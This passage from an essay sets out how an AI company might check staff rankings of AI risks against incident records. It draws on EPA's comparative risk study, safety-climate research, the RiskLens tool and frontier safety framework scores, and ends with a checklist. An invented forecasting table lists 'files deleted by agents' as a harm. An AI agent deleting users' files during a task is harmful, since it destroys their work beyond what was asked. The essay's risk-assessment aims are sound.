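Morgenstern concludes that EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the staff's estimates of risk. Accidental releases are an exception, because the public worried about chemical plant accidents but EPA put little effort into them.

The exercise used staff rankings to test EPA's spending, but didn't test the rankings themselves. It showed that the agency's experts disagreed with its priorities, but couldn't show whether the experts or the priorities were wrong. An AI company can learn more by comparing the staff's weight for each risk with the incident-derived weight and the risk's share of safety spending. If the two weights are similar but the spending share differs, the company has a much stronger reason to move money.

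A budget that doesn't match the staff's risk ranking can still be justified. Morgenstern notes that some problems, such as water pollution from industry and cities, posed little risk because EPA had worked hard on them. The staff had ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. EPA could therefore use the ranking as a guide to where to add effort, but not where to cut it, because nobody had estimated what would happen without those controls. The same applies to a company whose staff rank risks with today's safeguards in place.

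### What followed, and what critics said

In 1989 a new EPA administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to review the study. The board published *Reducing Risk* in September 1990. According to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the board declined to rank risks to human health but agreed that EPA's resources followed public perceptions more than scientific understanding. When EPA prepared its 1991 budget, it assessed how much each proposed change would raise or lower risk. EPA's ten regional offices and many states and cities later ran their own exercises.

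It is harder to tell whether the ranking changed how money was spent. Reilly writes in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991) that a recent strengthening of the Clean Air Act reflected the board's order of priorities. But the public was already worried about air pollution, so Congress might have acted anyway. EPA also had little freedom to act on the ranking. GAO reports that EPA, whose budget then exceeded $6 billion, could move at most $1 million between programmes within an appropriation without formal approval from Congress. A company's managers face fewer legal obstacles, though contracts and regulations may still determine part of their safety work.

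Some objections were about who should decide. At a 1990 GAO symposium, the counsel to a House committee argued that Congress has to respond to what the public considers serious, and that risk assessments alone aren't enough to set policy. The Science Advisory Board itself accepted that values should influence a ranking. Toxicologists have no special authority on whether a risk to infants is worse than the same risk to old people. Similarly, an AI company's engineers can estimate how many people a fraud will affect, but they have no more authority than those people on whether fraud is worse than a loss of privacy.

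Hammitt argues in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing up resources, because the largest risk may be expensive to reduce. Suppose fraud costs a company $6 million a year and leaks cost it $3 million. If spending another $100,000 would prevent $400,000 of losses from leaks but only $150,000 from fraud, the company should spend it on leaks. Hammitt would therefore rank the available actions by how much risk they remove per dollar. He also points out that the order of risks depends on how the list groups them, whereas actions can be compared one by one.

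He concedes that ranking actions takes far more information than ranking risks, and that a ranking of risks can substitute when larger risks are also cheaper to reduce. Morgenstern similarly suspects that the first steps on a neglected problem are usually the most cost-effective, but says his office did no analysis to support this. A company could use the comparison to pick five or six risks, then estimate the costs and benefits of specific projects for only those risks.

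People also used EPA's study in ways that went beyond its evidence. The staff had not estimated costs or benefits, but a law-school page that hosts the report describes it as having become a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections.

### Testing the rankings against next year

To find out whether staff can anticipate harm, a company needs incidents that happened after they answered. It can store the staff's forecasts in December, count the following year's incidents once most reports have come in, and see which method came closest. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the updated forecast treats the staff's belief as worth half a year and adds one year of records:

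| Harm | Staff's forecast | Last year's count | Updated forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| Fraud | 10 | 30 | 23 | 26 |
| Files deleted by agents | 15 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Total error | 25 | 15 | 9 | |

A company should judge staff opinion by whether adding it to the records improves the forecast. Here, the combined forecast beats last year's counts because staff foresaw the rise in deleted files, even though the staff's forecasts alone have the largest total error. A company that looked only at the first two columns would miss this and might stop asking staff. Three harms in one year are too few to show whether staff opinion reliably helps, so the company should repeat the test for several years with the full list.

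The prevention effect can also distort a forward test, because a warning will look mistaken if it leads the company to add a filter that prevents the harm. The company can ask staff for two forecasts, one assuming current safeguards and one assuming the planned changes, and score the one that matches what it did.

Changes in the records can also make the comparison misleading. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses two batches of AIAAIC incidents, with about 19 incidents a month up to October 2024 and about 84 a month from then until June 2026. Some of this increase may come from how the researchers or AIAAIC collected incidents. Staff who expected steady numbers would look badly wrong even if the mix of harms had stayed the same. This is another reason to ask staff for each harm's share of all incidents.

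Outsiders can run such tests too. The comparison by Gao and colleagues stopped at January 2025, so anyone could code later incidents from the same database and check the survey against them.

### Do perceptions of safety predict injuries?

Research on workplace accidents provides a partial precedent. "Safety climate" is psychologists' term for employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

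Many of these studies can't support calling safety climate a "predictor" of injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, accept that injuries are fewer where the climate supports safety, but point out that researchers have often compared climate with injuries that happened before the survey. A worker who saw a colleague lose a finger in March will probably give the company a low score in June. That produces a correlation even if the score contains no information about the next accident. Only studies that count injuries after the survey can test whether the score predicts them.

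Perceptions may affect injuries by changing behaviour. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found that safe behaviour was most strongly related to workers' safety knowledge and motivation, closely followed by safety climate, whether measured for individuals or groups.

This research doesn't show that employees can rank hazards correctly. A warehouse worker may know that managers ignore complaints without knowing whether forklifts or ladders cause more injuries. For an AI company, the research better supports adding a few questions about how managers treat safety, such as whether they would delay a release over an unresolved problem. The company could then check whether teams with low scores have more incidents over the next six months than higher-scoring teams with similar past incident records. Ignoring past incidents would repeat the mistake that Beus and colleagues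 describe.

### RiskLens, and whether incidents change minds

Staff might judge risks better if they saw past incidents relevant to their product. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens to find such incidents. It holds 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. GPT-4o describes each incident and product under eight headings, such as technology, application and type of user. A statistical model scores how well each incident fits a product, based on the matching headings and how similar the two descriptions are. The user sees the five best matches, along with an imagined scenario for the product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested remedies.

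For a digital wallet, RiskLens picked an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could read other people's private conversations. A simpler search by text similarity picked a controversy over the images used to train Adobe's image generator, which has little to do with a wallet.

The evidence is fairly good that RiskLens recommends more relevant incidents than the simpler search. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. These judgments weren't fully independent, because GPT-4o had also produced the relevance scores used to train RiskLens's model. But a human rater, one of the researchers, agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons. After the researchers added 13 headings that users had suggested, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 91% of comparisons. This increase doesn't show that the new version is better, because the researchers had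 also changed the judging criteria to reflect users' comments.

There is much less evidence that the tool improves people's judgement. Tang and colleagues recruited 21 graduate students and researchers, not developers' staff. Each drew a plan for assessing the risks of one product, used RiskLens, and could then revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, quality and confidence. But there was no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. People often think a plan has improved after spending longer on it, so the higher ratings may not be due to RiskLens.

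The question closest to ranking was whether participants' way of prioritising had improved, and it had one of the weakest results. Average agreement was 3.52, compared with 4.24 for considering a broader range of risks. One participant realised that the incident descriptions could "justify my rating", which may mean that the rating stayed the same and only the reasons improved. Another felt that the scores should change. The system recorded changes to the risk ratings, but Tang and colleagues don't report how many participants made them or whether the ratings went up or down.

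A company could test whether seeing matched incidents changes engineers' forecasts by showing them to a random half of its engineers before they all forecast next year's incidents. It should collect everyone's ranking first, because if staff have just read five incidents from AIAAIC, closer agreement between their rankings and AIAAIC's records is no longer independent evidence for either.

### What frontier developers have committed to

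Priorities should eventually affect what a company promises to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

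A company that wants to put severe and probable risks first needs to know how much severity and probability it will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining this risk tolerance, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%.

If the company stated how many incidents a year it tolerates, it could use the updated rates to decide whether to act. In the earlier example, the updated rate was 2.8 incidents a year, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.2. If the company tolerates one incident a year, the whole interval is above its limit and it should act. If it tolerates three, the limit falls inside the interval, so the company can't yet tell whether it has a problem. Without a stated limit, managers can draw whichever conclusion suits them from the same rate.

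Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Such a company could use incidents that fit none of its categories to decide when to add another.

The scores measure what companies had published by 2025, not what they did. A company might rank its risks carefully in private and publish nothing about it. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, because the standard they used comes from industries with decades of practice.

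### A checklist for published comparisons

The first four questions matter most, because good statistics can't repair a comparison of the wrong people, questions or events.

1. **Who answered?** Look for the respondents' employers and roles, and for how many people the researchers invited as well as how many replied.
2. **What exactly did they judge?** The question, the time period and the assumed safeguards should match the records.
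3. **Did respondents and coders use the same list?** Check for overlapping items, and for causes that no news report would reveal.
4. **What counts as an incident?** Software flaws, warnings and safety tests are not recorded harm.
5. **How accurate are the labels?** At least two people should have coded a sample independently, with results for each category.
6. **What happened to risks with no incidents?** A weight of zero is a warning sign, above all for catastrophes.
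7. **How uncertain is the agreement?** Look for an interval that allows for the number of risks on the list.
8. **When did the researchers choose their method?** If they chose it after seeing the data, look for results from other reasonable methods.
9. **Which explanations for the gaps did they test?** "Staff are out of touch" needs evidence against under-reporting and successful prevention.
10. **If they combined the lists, does the order survive other weights?** They should show at least one alternative.
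11. **Did anyone test the ranking on later incidents?** The staff's answers should improve on a forecast that simply repeats last year's counts.
12. **Can an outsider repeat the work?** That takes the questionnaire, the anonymised answers, the incident codes and the formula.
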